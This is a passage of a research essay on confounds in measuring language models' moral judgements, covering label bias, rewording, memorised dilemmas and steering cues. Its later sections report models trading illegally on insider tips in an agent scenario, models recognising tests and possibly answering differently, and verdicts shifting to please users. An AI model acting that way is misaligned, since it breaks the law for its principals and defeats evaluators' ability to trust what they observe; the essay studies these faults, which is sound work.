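| Pets / humans | 6,278 / 2,039 | pets, 0.51 | 4,115 / 4,176 | humans, 0.01 |
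| More / fewer lives | 6,256 / 2,086 | more, 0.50 | 4,098 / 4,263 | fewer, 0.02 |
| Old / young | 6,385 / 2,071 | old, 0.51 | 4,176 / 4,186 | none |
| High / low status | 6,237 / 2,070 | high, 0.50 | 4,110 / 4,158 | low, 0.01 |
| Fit / less fit | 6,109 / 2,094 | fit, 0.49 | 4,156 / 4,350 | less fit, 0.02 |
| Men / women | 6,249 / 2,126 | men, 0.49 | 4,152 / 4,060 | men, 0.01 |

The confound was worse for passengers and pedestrians. In all 24,831 scenarios that set one against the other, the passengers had the same case label and the pedestrians had the other. A model that favours pedestrians and a model that favours their label would give the same answers, so no analysis of those data could tell them apart. The same was true of swerving and driving straight on.

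### How much the imbalance explains

Few models give the same answer every time. If a model chooses "Case 1" with probability *q* whatever the scenario contains, the apparent preferences in the table are multiplied by 2*q* − 1. In Oh and Demberg's replication with the original prompt, Llama 2 chose "Case 1" in 53% of its valid answers. A constant bias of that size would create an apparent preference of only about 0.03. The imbalance explains the reversal under "(A)" and "(B)" very well, but it explains Llama 2's original preferences much less well, unless the bias was far stronger in some kinds of scenario than in others.

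For GPT-4, the effect could be larger. On the rebalanced scenarios, it chose "Case 2" in 59% of replies and "Case 1" in 33%, with the rest invalid. If it had favoured "Case 2" as strongly in Takemoto's study, and fitness had no effect on its choices, it would have appeared to favour the less fit by about 0.14. This may explain GPT-4's odd preference, since Oh and Demberg found no clear preference about fitness after rebalancing. The explanation fits GPT-3.5 less well, since it chose "Case 2" in only 51% of valid answers.

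Oh and Demberg did not retest PaLM 2, the model that Takemoto found to be furthest from human preferences. Takemoto reported that it favoured humans, women and the less fit, and slightly favoured smaller groups and people of low status. A lean towards "Case 2" would produce all of these preferences. When Takemoto asked for reasons, the model often replied that fewer people would die, even when the groups were the same size or it had saved the smaller one. Takemoto suggested that the model had overgeneralised from its training data, but a model that chose by label and then produced a stock justification would give the same replies.

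This can be tested because Takemoto published the responses. For each attribute in the table, both arrangements occur thousands of times. An analyst can calculate how often PaLM 2 spared women when they were in Case 1 and when they were in Case 2, then average the two rates with equal weight to cancel out any constant lean towards either label. The same correction is impossible for passengers and pedestrians because one of the two arrangements never occurs.

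### Which preferences survived

On the rebalanced scenarios, Oh and Demberg found AMCEs close to zero on many attributes for OLMo, a small open model. One version of it chose "Case 2" 99% of the time, so the near-zero AMCEs are correct. The earlier design had made this habit look like a set of values. They also report that the OLMo models markedly preferred passengers to pedestrians. For the version that nearly always chose "Case 2", however, the evidence for this preference comes from 237 of about 25,000 answers, which could shift the AMCE by only about 0.02.

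Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still had consistent preferences on several attributes, though many differed substantially from those in the original study. For Llama 3.1 70B, Oh and Demberg also selected about a thousand scenarios per attribute in which the two groups differed only in that attribute. They varied the prompt in seven ways, including the label and content swaps, different separators and a question mark in the instructions. A scenario counted as flipped unless the model chose the same group under the original prompt, the variant with "Case" labels and the variant with letters.

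| Attribute | Flipped when the groups swapped places | Flipped, average of seven variants |
|---|---|---|
| Humans or pets | 4% | 16% |
| More or fewer lives | 16% | 22% |
| High or low status | 39% | 45% |
| Young or old | 73% | 59% |
| Men or women | 76% | 70% |
| Fit or less fit | 78% | 59% |

Three random guesses between two options would fail to all agree 75% of the time. The preferences for humans over pets and for saving more lives clearly survived. The result for status was intermediate. For age, sex and fitness, the choice when the groups swapped places was no more stable than a guess.

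Oh and Demberg took flip rates near 50% as a sign that another model, Llama 3 8B, couldn't tell the groups apart. With three answers to compare, 50% is better than guessing. Their conclusion still looks right, because the model's flip rates were between 64% and 81% when the groups swapped places.

Oh and Demberg also conclude that the models are incapable of complex moral reasoning, but the evidence for this is weaker. If a model gives no weight to a person's sex, neither group is favoured, and a forced choice will follow the label. Its answers would then flip as often as those of a model that didn't understand the dilemma. Oh and Demberg did rule out one simpler failure. When the choice was between killing people and sparing them, Llama 3.1 70B spared them 99% of the time on average with "Case" labels and 94% with letters. Accuracy fell to 79% when "(B)" came before "(A)", so part of the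 instability under that variant reflects an unfamiliar layout.

Oh and Demberg also found that Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer across all 16 versions of the prompt in only 12.6% of scenarios. Some of that inconsistency could be random variation, because they sampled replies at a temperature of 0.6 and reported no reruns of the identical prompt. Even if the version had no effect, a model that gave its usual answer 90% of the time would answer all 16 the same way in only 19% of scenarios. The variants clearly mattered, but it's impossible to tell how much from this figure.

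### What balancing leaves hidden

Balancing the labels across the options keeps a label bias from being mistaken for a preference, but the balanced average can hide the bias, as averages over question forms do. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) gives an example in which Claude Opus answered one dilemma 20 times under each assignment of the labels and chose "B" all 40 times, so it chose each option exactly 50% of the time. The paper recommends that any score that could hide such behaviour be published with the share of dilemmas on which the model sticks to one letter.

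A researcher has to ask each dilemma in both orders to find the ones where the order changes the answer. Randomising the order corrects the average but tests only one version of each scenario. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) asked a model to compare pairs of statements in both orders in two replications of political science studies. The model favoured the statement shown second by 0.036 on the probability scale in the first study and by only 0.003 in the second. But reversing the order changed 8.8% of the choices in the first study and 8.5% in the second, compared with 1.4% when identical requests were repeated. In the second study, the changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. Because the average bias differed between the studies, a correction estimated on one set of questions may not suit another.

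Label biases may also affect comparisons between models of different sizes. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations with up to a trillion parameters. The distance between a model's nine AMCEs and the human ones fell by about 21% for each tenfold increase in size. Takemoto generated the scenarios by the 2023 method and does not mention rebalancing them. Takemoto cites Oh and Demberg only to note that other prompts might give different numbers, and expects the trend to hold.

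Larger models may well be closer to human preferences, but the reason is uncertain. Oh and Demberg found that larger models depended less on labels, and a strong label bias puts a model far from human preferences whether or not the scenarios are balanced. In unbalanced scenarios it produces false preferences, such as favouring pets, and in balanced ones it pushes every AMCE towards zero, which is far from the human value wherever people's preferences are strong. Larger models could therefore move closer to human preferences because their label bias is weaker, without any change in what they favour. To distinguish this from a change in preferences, a study would need to report each model's label bias alongside its distance from human preferences.

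### Details the scenario leaves unstated

Even with perfect randomisation, two scenarios that differ in one stated detail may differ in many unstated ones, because the model fills in details that the scenario leaves out. Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, demonstrated this with shopping. They chose 40 common products, such as crisps, batteries and Coca-Cola, and set 11 prices for each, from zero to twice the regular price. They asked GPT-4o mini 50 times at each price whether it would buy the product. For comparison, they asked 1,000 people the same kind of question, excluding nine who failed attention checks. Each person saw all 40 products at random prices.

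People bought less as prices rose, but the model's purchases rose at first and fell only at higher prices. This pattern remained when Gui and Toubia removed the price of zero, which might never have appeared in the model's training data.

To find the cause, they asked the model to fill in blanks. When the stated price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for a rival brand and for the customer's previous purchase, and a later expiry date. These guesses are sensible, since heavily discounted yoghurt is often close to its expiry date, but the experiment was supposed to change only the price.

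The prompt allows two questions. One is what the customer would do if an experimenter set the price, and the other is what customers do when they happen to find that price in a shop. In the notation of causal inference, these are *P*(*Y* | do(*D*)) and *P*(*Y* | *D*), with *D* for the price and *Y* for the purchase. Gui and Toubia point out that if two questions have different correct answers but share a prompt, no model can answer both correctly, however advanced it is. For a simple linear relationship, the measured effect is

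$$b = \beta + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(U, D)}{\mathrm{Var}(D)}$$

where β is the effect of price alone and *U* stands for everything else that influences the purchase. Suppose that doubling the price would cut purchases by 30 percentage points if nothing else changed. If the model also assumes that rival brands have become dearer, and that assumption adds 20 points, the measured fall is only 10.

*Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) describes the same problem in human survey respondents. If a survey calls a country "a democracy", respondents also change their beliefs about where it is. Their answers about whether to go to war with it may then depend on its location as well as its political system. An experiment has information equivalence when its versions lead respondents to different beliefs only about the feature under study. Random assignment cannot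 guarantee this, because respondents form the extra beliefs after reading the text.

Details in moral scenarios often suggest other details. A model that learns that one victim is old may assume that the victim has poorer health and fewer years left to live. Whether this assumption is a confound depends on the research question. A researcher studying how the model treats old people can count it as part of that treatment. But if the claim is that the model values youth for its own sake, the assumption is a confound, because it could also explain the model's choices and the AMCE for age can't rule it out.

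### Adding detail or revealing the design

Stating the missing details and keeping them constant can introduce a new distortion. Gui and Toubia gave the model 500 invented shoppers per product, each with details such as age, income and household. The demand curve improved but was still wrong. They then also fixed the price of a rival drink at $8.26, the regular price of Coca-Cola. The simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the rival and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often don't check the rival's price, but the prompt had made it the most noticeable fact in the scenario.

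Gui and Toubia used data from another panel of real people and added characteristics to the prompt step by step. With 14 demographic variables, the average error in the predicted purchase rate was 0.225. Adding a score for how readily each person spends money reduced the error to 0.097. Further additions, including risk aversion, numeracy and attitudes to the environment, mostly increased it, and with 30 variables it was 0.193. Gui and Toubia suggest that the model gave too much weight to whatever the prompt mentioned. But they added the variables in only one order, so the results don't show whether the error rose because of the number of details or because of a few unhelpful ones.

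Moral scenarios carry the same risk. Saying in every version that both victims are healthy would stop a model from inferring health from age, but could also make health seem important. Dafoe and colleagues faced a similar limit with people, since extra details help with the beliefs they mention and closely related ones but leave others unchanged. Another option is to build chance into the story, for instance by saying that a lottery decided who was on which track. The reader then has less reason to infer anything from the arrangement, but a lottery may raise moral issues of its own.

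Gui and Toubia's preferred remedy is to tell the model about the experiment. Their revised prompt explained that the price was drawn at random from a stated range and that the customer didn't know this. Errors fell for every GPT model they tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1% and just over 60%. GPT-4o mini's error fell from 0.532 to 0.397, which is still very inaccurate. Guessing 50% every time gives an average error of at most 0.5, so the original prompt did worse than a fixed guess and the revised prompt may not have done much better than one.

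The revised prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert predicting what customers would do. The improvement could come from the disclosure, the new role or both. Testing all four combinations of role and disclosure would separate their effects.

A more basic objection to disclosing the design is that people who know what a study is about may give the answer they think the researcher wants, and a model might too. Gui and Toubia accept that this is why studies of people hide the design, but argue that with simulated participants the confounding this causes can outweigh the benefit. The objection is weaker for their purpose, because they want to predict what people buy and can compare the predictions with real choices. The error fell when they disclosed the design, and it might not have fallen if disclosure had merely made the model's answers plausible.

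A moral audit has no such benchmark, because it measures the model's own judgement. Telling a model that the sex of the victims varies at random comes close to telling it that it is being tested for sexism. It might then treat men and women alike in the test but differently elsewhere, and the researcher could not detect this from its answers. Disclosure is therefore a poor default for auditing moral judgements, though a researcher could run the scenarios with and without it to see whether the verdicts change. Gui and Toubia's blank-filling test carries less risk. In separate conversations, the researcher asks the model to fill in the victims' health, their family circumstances or the cause of the accident under each version of the scenario. If the guesses differ between versions, those details are possible confounds.

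### Minimal pairs and unintended edits

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in only one feature, so the other features are held fixed rather than averaged out as in a factorial design. If the verdicts differ by more than the noise floor, the edit caused the difference. The result is easy to interpret but applies to only one background story, so researchers need many pairs before they can generalise.

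Himmelreich's variants of the trolley problem show how hard it is to change just one thing. One variant changed only the order of the answers, asking for "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No". Another replaced the trolley problem's name with a description, to test whether the name triggers a trained response. But the new text was also several sentences longer, put the people on the tracks and spelled out what would happen under each choice, so a difference in the responses could come from any of these changes. A third variant combined the description with the reversed answers, so the four prompts, including the original, form a two-by-two design for answer order and description.

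Researchers can avoid many accidental changes by swapping single words in a template, such as "man" for "woman". Natural stories are harder to edit, because changing the narrator from a husband to a wife affects pronouns, names and other details throughout. A language model can make these edits quickly, but it may also correct the spelling, shorten sentences or soften the tone. Researchers would then be comparing a person's original with a model's tidied version, and the two would differ in more than the narrator's sex.

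One way to correct for this is to rewrite the text twice. The editing model first changes the narrator from a husband to a wife, then changes the wife in that new version back to a husband. The researcher compares the two rewritten texts and leaves out the original. In an invented example, a model blames the narrator in 50% of the original stories. Tidying the prose lowers that rate by 8 points, and making the narrator a woman raises it by 3.

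| Version | Narrator | Prose | Blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | man | untidied | 50% |
| First rewrite | woman | tidied | 45% |
| Second rewrite | man | tidied | 42% |

Comparing the two rewrites shows that women receive 3 points more blame. If we compared the original with the first rewrite instead, we would wrongly conclude that they receive 5 points less.

The method assumes that the second rewrite does no further tidying. If further tidying lowered blame by another 2 points, the estimate would be 5 instead of 3. Another option is to compare against a single rewrite that leaves the narrator unchanged, so that both texts have been edited once, although a model with nothing to change may edit more lightly. Neither method removes side effects that occur in only one direction. If the editing model gives female narrators more emotional language and removes it when it changes them back,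 the tone will still differ between the two texts. Comparing the versions word by word before the judging begins can catch such changes.

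## Rewording, the narrator's voice and familiar dilemmas

Comparing two versions of a story word by word shows what an edit changed, but not whether the change matters morally. Changing one letter can turn "to shame him" into "to shave him", while a completely reworded story can raise the same moral question as the original. Researchers therefore have to decide which versions deserve the same verdict before they can count a changed verdict as a fault in the model.

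### Making and checking a rewrite

One way to keep the meaning fixed is to use logically equivalent wordings. Elkins and Chun (2025), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, gave 23 models positively and negatively framed versions of the same question that were logically equivalent, and converted the answers to a common direction. But logical equivalence doesn't guarantee that two wordings mean the same in every respect, as the case of "forbid" and "not allow" showed.

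No such rule exists for rewriting whole stories, so researchers often ask a language model to do it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and did not use it as a judge because models may favour their own text. Gemini made eleven edited versions of each of their Reddit dilemmas. Three versions had a small edit (a sentence cut, an irrelevant sentence added or a trivial detail changed), two retold the whole story, and six added cues meant to push the verdict one way. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B then gave about 129,000 verdicts on the edited stories.

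Two people checked 100 of the rewrites. Both said the core conflict had survived in all 100, and both passed 94 overall. They agreed much less about unintended changes. One found them in 19 rewrites and the other in 8, and they gave the same answer for 75 of the 100, so only one rewrite was on both lists. Chance alone would produce an overlap of one or two. Neither list is therefore a reliable count, though at least one reader noticed an unintended change in 26 rewrites.

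Even an edit that follows the instructions can be questionable. Gemini had to remove one "non-essential" sentence from each story. From a story about body image, it removed the sentence giving the narrator's age, height and weight, which a reader could reasonably think mattered. At least three of the four models changed their verdict.

A stronger check is to have one group of people judge the original and another judge the rewrite. If the two groups reach similar verdicts, the edit is neutral for human judges. The difference between their verdicts also gives a benchmark for how far a model's verdicts should move.

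### What changed when the story was retold

Retelling a story flipped verdicts about three times as often as a small edit did. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute this to narrative perspective, but one of the two retellings kept the first-person narration of the original posts and still flipped 21.3% of verdicts. The third-person retelling flipped 27.3%.

The first-person retelling differed from the original in other ways. Gemini removed the references to Reddit and its slang, and ended the story with a question such as "Am I at fault?" The judging prompt also changed, from a question about a forum post with the forum's labels, such as NTA for "Not the Asshole", to a question about an "ethical dilemma" with plainer labels, such as "Not_At_Fault". Any of these changes could have flipped verdicts.

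Subtracting 21.3 from 27.3 would not isolate the effect of the narrator, because the two retellings may have flipped different verdicts. A crossed design would isolate it. In this invented example, the numbers are the share of stories in which a model blames the narrator:

| | Forum labels | Plain labels |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 40% | 47% |
| Third person | 42% | 49% |

Of the 9-point difference in blame between the top-left and bottom-right cells, the narrator accounts for 2 points and the labels for 7. A study that ran only those two cells would report that third-person narration raises blame by 9 points.

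### Whether the narrator is evidence

If the labels had stayed the same and the verdicts had still changed with the narrator, it would be debatable whether that was a fault. The events are the same in both versions, so someone who asks about a friend's quarrel should arguably get the same answer as someone who asks about their own.

On the other hand, the narrator's voice helps readers judge how far to trust the account. People tend to leave out their own worst moments, so a sensible reader discounts what they say about themselves. A neutral third-person account reads more like an established record. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that a retelling can subtly change the implied agency, the prominence of a person's intentions, and the social distance from the events, all of which can matter morally.

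If this defence is right and the models discount first-person accounts as self-serving, a neutral retelling should help the narrator, because the favourable details now seem to come from someone impartial. But after the retellings, more verdicts moved from clearing the narrator to blaming them (1,852) than from blaming to clearing (1,254). That pattern fits a model that is lenient towards the person it is talking to. The evidence is weak, however, because these counts combine both retellings and the labels changed as well. A better test would tell every version in the third person and vary only whether the account is attributed to the man himself, his girlfriend or a neighbour.

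The study's main worked example keeps the same narrator but changes how he sounds. A man's girlfriend often becomes anxious after drinking caffeine. When she asks him to make her an Earl Grey, he asks if she is sure and tries to nudge her out of it, and she feels judged. Three of the four models said that no one was at fault, and the fourth blamed only her. Gemini then replaced his closing question, "Am I the asshole for questioning her decision??", with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Van Nuenen and Sachdeva designed this edit to help him, but three models now blamed him, and Claude called him "paternalistic".

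He responds to her request for tea in the same way in both versions. His later confidence is irrelevant if the question is only whether he was wrong to challenge her choice, but it may count if the question covers how he treated her overall, because someone who has upset his partner and sees nothing to reconsider has arguably behaved worse than someone who wonders if he was wrong. The edit also both removed his doubt and added a claim of innocence, so a version with neither sentence would help to show which change affected the verdict. The example is also extreme, since across all the dilemmas such self-justifying lines raised blame of the narrator by only 1.9 percentage points.

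The verdict on the tea story was probably easy to flip because most models started from "no one at fault", the verdict that flipped most often in the study. Its exact flip rate is unclear, because Van Nuenen and Sachdeva give 30.2% in one place and 54.0% in another. The 54.0% figure appears alongside rates of 50.6% for "all at fault", 29.8% for "self at fault" and 8.9% for "other at fault". Since "other at fault" made up 55.6% of the original verdicts, those four rates imply that at least 18% of all verdicts flipped, but the reported total is 12.4%. Neither 30.2% nor 54.0% is safe to use, though "no one at fault" has the highest flip rate in both passages. If that ranking is right, a test set with more blameless conflicts would produce a higher overall flip rate from the same models.

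### One scenario in 37 wordings

A test of insider trading shows how much wording can change a model's behaviour in a single scenario. In 2024, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn published a scenario in which the model plays an AI trading agent whose company is at risk of bankruptcy. The agent receives a tip about an unannounced merger and has to decide whether to trade on it illegally. Other researchers later tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on the original wording and 36 variants, running each version 300 times. The variants changed names, punctuation, formatting or sentences, or rewrote the whole scenario.

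The GPT and Claude models never made the trade. DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3 all did, at rates that depended heavily on the wording. For three of these four, the violation rate went from zero under one wording to between 70% and 88% under another.

Some of the wordings were not equivalent. In the original, "a reliable source" reports the merger and the stock "will skyrocket". In one complete rewrite, the tip comes from "a contact" and the stock "should jump significantly". The rewrite makes the gain smaller and less certain, which is a reason to trade less often.

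The effect of company names is harder to attribute to chance. Llama 3.3 traded illegally in 88% of runs when its employer was called Phoenix Asset Management, 77% for WhiteStone Inc, 53% for Granite Capital and 43% for Meridian Partners. If the true rates were equal, the highest and lowest of four such estimates would typically differ by about 6 points, but they differed by 45.

This result need not conflict with the low flip rate for small edits to Reddit stories, because the two tests measured different things. The trading test records what a model does in a role where the law is clear, while in the Reddit study it gives its opinion of someone else's quarrel. The Reddit figure is also an average over thousands of dilemmas. The trading test compares the most extreme results across many wordings of one scenario, so it shows how bad the problem can get but not how common it is.

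Flip rates can also hide large changes in choice rates. Suppose a model picks an option with probability *p* under one wording and *q* under another, and each wording runs once. The chance of getting different answers is

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = \underbrace{p(1-p) + q(1-q)}_{\text{average noise floor}} + (p-q)^2$$

Llama 3.3's choice rate is 0.773 at WhiteStone and 0.430 at Meridian, with noise floors of 35% and 49%. The flip rate between the two is 54%, which is only 12 points above the average noise floor of 42%, even though the choice rates differ by 34 points. A 10-point difference would raise the flip rate by just one point. When a model's answers to a scenario vary between runs, comparing choice rates over many runs is therefore much more sensitive than counting flips.

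All four models that broke the law did so more often under the published wording than on average across the variants. The researchers who ran the test suggest that the variants may have removed a subtle cue, or that the models may have learned to imitate the misbehaviour described in the 2024 paper. The difference could also be a selection effect. The scenario became well known because it got a model to trade illegally, so its wording may be unusually effective at this, and most changes would then lower the rate.

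### Familiar dilemmas

If a model saw a dilemma and people's answers to it during training, it may be able to give the usual verdict without weighing the details. Researchers can't easily avoid familiar material. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of datasets, finds that new datasets build on existing ones, which reinforces the original material's shortcomings and makes them harder to see. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose posts from early 2025 to reduce the overlap with training data, but even new posts belong to a familiar genre.

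Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, made small edits that were supposed to change the verdict. They took 30 of the 464 scenarios on which Dillion and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's. For each one, they wrote a version with similar words and a different meaning. They then asked 374 people in the US to rate either the originals or the edited versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both sets to four models. These are some of the average ratings:

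| Original → edited version | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Closing the lift on an elderly neighbour → an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

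Across all 30 scenarios, people's ratings changed by an average of 2.20 points. GPT-4o mini's changed by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75, Llama 3.1 70B's by 1.18 and Centaur's by 1.25. The correlation between each model's ratings and people's was at least 0.97 for the original scenarios but only 0.46 to 0.64 for the edited versions.

A test of rewording needs edits like these as well as neutral ones. A model that ignored a story's details would look perfectly robust if the test used only neutral edits. GPT-4o mini's rating of the beard story is stable because the model ignores those details.

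Memorised verdicts would produce this pattern, but so would other faults. "Cut the beard off of a local elder to shave him" looks like a typing error, and a model might silently correct it. The instructions said that surprising words were not errors, but this may have had little effect. A model might also often overlook single words, in which case it would fail on unfamiliar stories too. A researcher could separate these explanations by writing new scenarios and editing them in the same way. If the model follows the edits in the new scenarios but not in the published ones, memorisation becomes the likely cause.

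The four models are also old, and newer evidence suggests that models are not generally insensitive to meaning. In *Between Rules and Reality*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) varied dilemmas in ways known to shift human judgement, such as changing the consequences or the relationships between the people. Nearly all of the 22 models they tested changed their judgements, though models and people were most affected by different variations.

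Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, compared published dilemmas with new ones. Six models and a group of lay people answered questions about twelve published vignettes, such as which features mattered morally and why. In a second experiment, they did the same for twelve vignettes from an unpublished collection, which GPT-4o had edited to remove morally loaded language. In each experiment, nearly 600 people compared pairs of answers and chose the better one.

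On the published vignettes, four of the six models beat the lay people at identifying morally relevant features, and none did significantly worse on any of the five questions. On the new vignettes, no model beat the lay people at identifying those features, and three did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score relative to the human answers dropped the most, from +0.14 to −0.35 in log-odds. This means the raters would prefer its answer to the human one about 53% of the time on published vignettes and 41% on new ones.

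This could be a sign of memorisation, but Kilov and colleagues changed several things at once. The new vignettes were unfamiliar, lacked loaded language and buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. Different people also wrote the human answers used as the benchmark. The researchers picked the best answer for each vignette, so a stronger set of human answers in the second experiment would have made every model look worse. The raters were mostly from North America in the first experiment and from the UK in the second.

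The experiments are good evidence that strong performance on published vignettes may not carry over to less tidy ones. To measure how much of the drop comes from lost familiarity, the experiments would have needed a crossed design, with published and new vignettes each written in both styles. They also provide little evidence about whether familiarity changes a model's verdicts, because the raters judged the quality of the reasoning.

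### When a model recognises a test

A model that has never seen a particular dilemma may still recognise it as the kind researchers write. It might then give the answer that a test seems likely to reward, or treat the situation as unreal.

Models can often recognise tests when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, which here is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

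This measurement has its own confounds. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote the replies in the real conversations explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like those conversations seemed. All the judges rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most natural. Other researchers look for signs that a model recognises a test by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on its internal activity. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that such probes mostly respond to the structured format typical of benchmarks.

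A model that can spot a test when asked won't necessarily notice one unprompted. Reported rates of unprompted recognition vary widely. Li and colleagues cite reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet remarked on being tested in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming, and that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For models that don't reason before answering, the rate was below 1%. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports extremely low rates in its own tests. All of these rates are lower bounds, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

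None of these rates comes from moral dilemmas, and recognition probably depends on the dilemma. The UK AI Security Institute notes in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that some tasks may unavoidably look like tests, because models are probably not yet doing such high-stakes work. A dilemma about a runaway trolley has the same problem, whereas one about a quarrel over tea could easily come from a real user.

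Presenting many dilemmas in one conversation makes a model more likely to recognise that it is being tested. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), a model playing a sceptical character asked if the evaluator was "cataloging my ethical framework", and the characters became more aware of the test as the session went on. Starting a new conversation for each dilemma avoids this build-up.

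The evidence on whether recognition changes the answer is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes two studies of this. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff added or removed remarks about being tested in the reasoning of eight open-weight models, and found little effect on benchmarks that included moral reasoning. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often on a safety benchmark. Both results can be right, since the models and tasks differed. Removing a remark also doesn't remove the model's recognition, so the first study is better evidence about the effect of the remarks than about the effect of recognition.

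The direction of any effect is also hard to predict. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link spontaneous recognition to more refusals and higher safety scores. But *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that models may also comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences. In a dilemma, a model might likewise sacrifice one person to save five more readily if it thinks none of them exist. Auditors therefore can't correct for recognition by assuming that it always makes a model look better. In one case reported in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

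An auditor can at least check whether the model recognises some prompt variants as tests more readily than others. After collecting the verdicts, the auditor shows the model each version in a new conversation and asks whether it looks like a test or a real request. If the answers differ between versions, recognition is another possible explanation for any change in verdict between them. This check would be useful for the retold Reddit stories, because a neutral account of "the main person" and "their partner" looks more like an exam question than a request for advice. The models may have responded to that as well as to the change of narrator.

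## Added cues that push towards one answer

Most of the edits discussed so far were not meant to change the verdict. Real users, however, often try to influence it by saying which answer they would like, reporting what their friends think or showing that they are upset. A model that looks neutral without such cues may shift its verdict when they favour one answer but not when they favour the other.

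For example, Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned off was about evenly split between saving men and saving women. Telling the model it was a man changed nothing, but when told it was a woman, it saved the women 99% of the time. A test without a cue would have recorded only the even split. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) report this result in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, using an audit they designed to find such cases.

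### Three versions of each scenario

Blandfort and colleagues ran every scenario without a cue, with a cue towards option A, and with the same cue pointing towards option B. Their main test, moral triage, asks which of two groups to save from death. The groups have one to ten members each and differ in sex, age, wealth, nationality or handedness. The seven cues were:

- a user's preference ("I personally would prefer to save" one group)
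- an emotional appeal ("It would make me really happy")
- a survey in which people preferred one group
- hearsay to the same effect
- a claim about whom "a helpful and thoughtful AI assistant" would favour
- a role, such as "You are a poor person"
- three worked examples in which the favoured group wins despite being smaller

They also adapted two existing tests. BBQ, a test of social bias, contains stories followed by questions they don't answer, such as whether a grandmother or her grandson was uncomfortable using a phone. DailyDilemmas contains everyday conflicts between values such as honesty and loyalty, so its cues named a value instead of a group. They tested five models, each with and without reasoning: GPT-5.2, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 235B, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2.

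Let *f*₀ be the choice rate for an option without a cue, and *f*₁ the rate with a cue towards that option. The shift is *f*₁ − *f*₀. Steerability is the same change measured in log-odds:

$$s = \ln\frac{f_1}{1-f_1} - \ln\frac{f_0}{1-f_0}$$

Log-odds give more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, where there is little room left to move. A cue backfires if *s* is negative. The asymmetry is *s*(B) − *s*(A), which is positive if the model is easier to push towards B.

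In the most striking case, DeepSeek without reasoning answered BBQ questions about which of two people, one old and one not, had a good quality. It chose one age group 47% of the time. Adding one sentence about what a helpful and thoughtful assistant would favour raised that to 95%, and adding the matching sentence for the other group instead cut it to 2%.

| Cue towards | Rate for that group, before → after | Shift | Steerability |
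|---|---|---|---|
| This age group | 47% → 95% | +48 points | 3.06 |
| The other group | 53% → 98% | +45 points | 3.77 |

The first cue looks slightly stronger in percentage points, but the second looks stronger by 0.71 in log-odds. Anyone who claims that a model is easier to push one way therefore needs to state the scale.

BBQ also makes large shifts more likely. Its stories support neither answer, and Blandfort and colleagues had removed the option "unknown". The model therefore had to guess, with the added sentence as its only hint. The result shows how easily one sentence can steer a guess, but it is weaker evidence about how stable the model's moral views are.

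### How far the cues moved the answers

On average, a cue shifted the choice rate by 15.0 percentage points on triage, 17.7 on BBQ and 12.3 on DailyDilemmas. Rerunning the cue-free prompts changed the rate by only 1.1, 1.7 and 2.5 points. The two sets of figures are comparable because both are differences between two choice rates, though the triage and BBQ reruns covered only the models without reasoning.

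Blandfort and colleagues then looked at neutral conditions, meaning combinations of a model, a comparison and a cue in which the choice rate without a cue was not detectably different from 50%. On triage, 44.4% of these conditions had a significant asymmetry, or 43.0% after correction for the number of tests. On BBQ, the share was 39.3%, or 28.6% after correction. On DailyDilemmas, it was only 8.8%, but an even split means less there because the two options stand for different values.

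The triage result is more reliable than the BBQ result because it is based on 135 neutral conditions rather than 28. Even if the 28 BBQ conditions were independent, the 95% interval around 39.3% would run from about 24% to 58%. They aren't independent, because the same model and topic recur with different cues.

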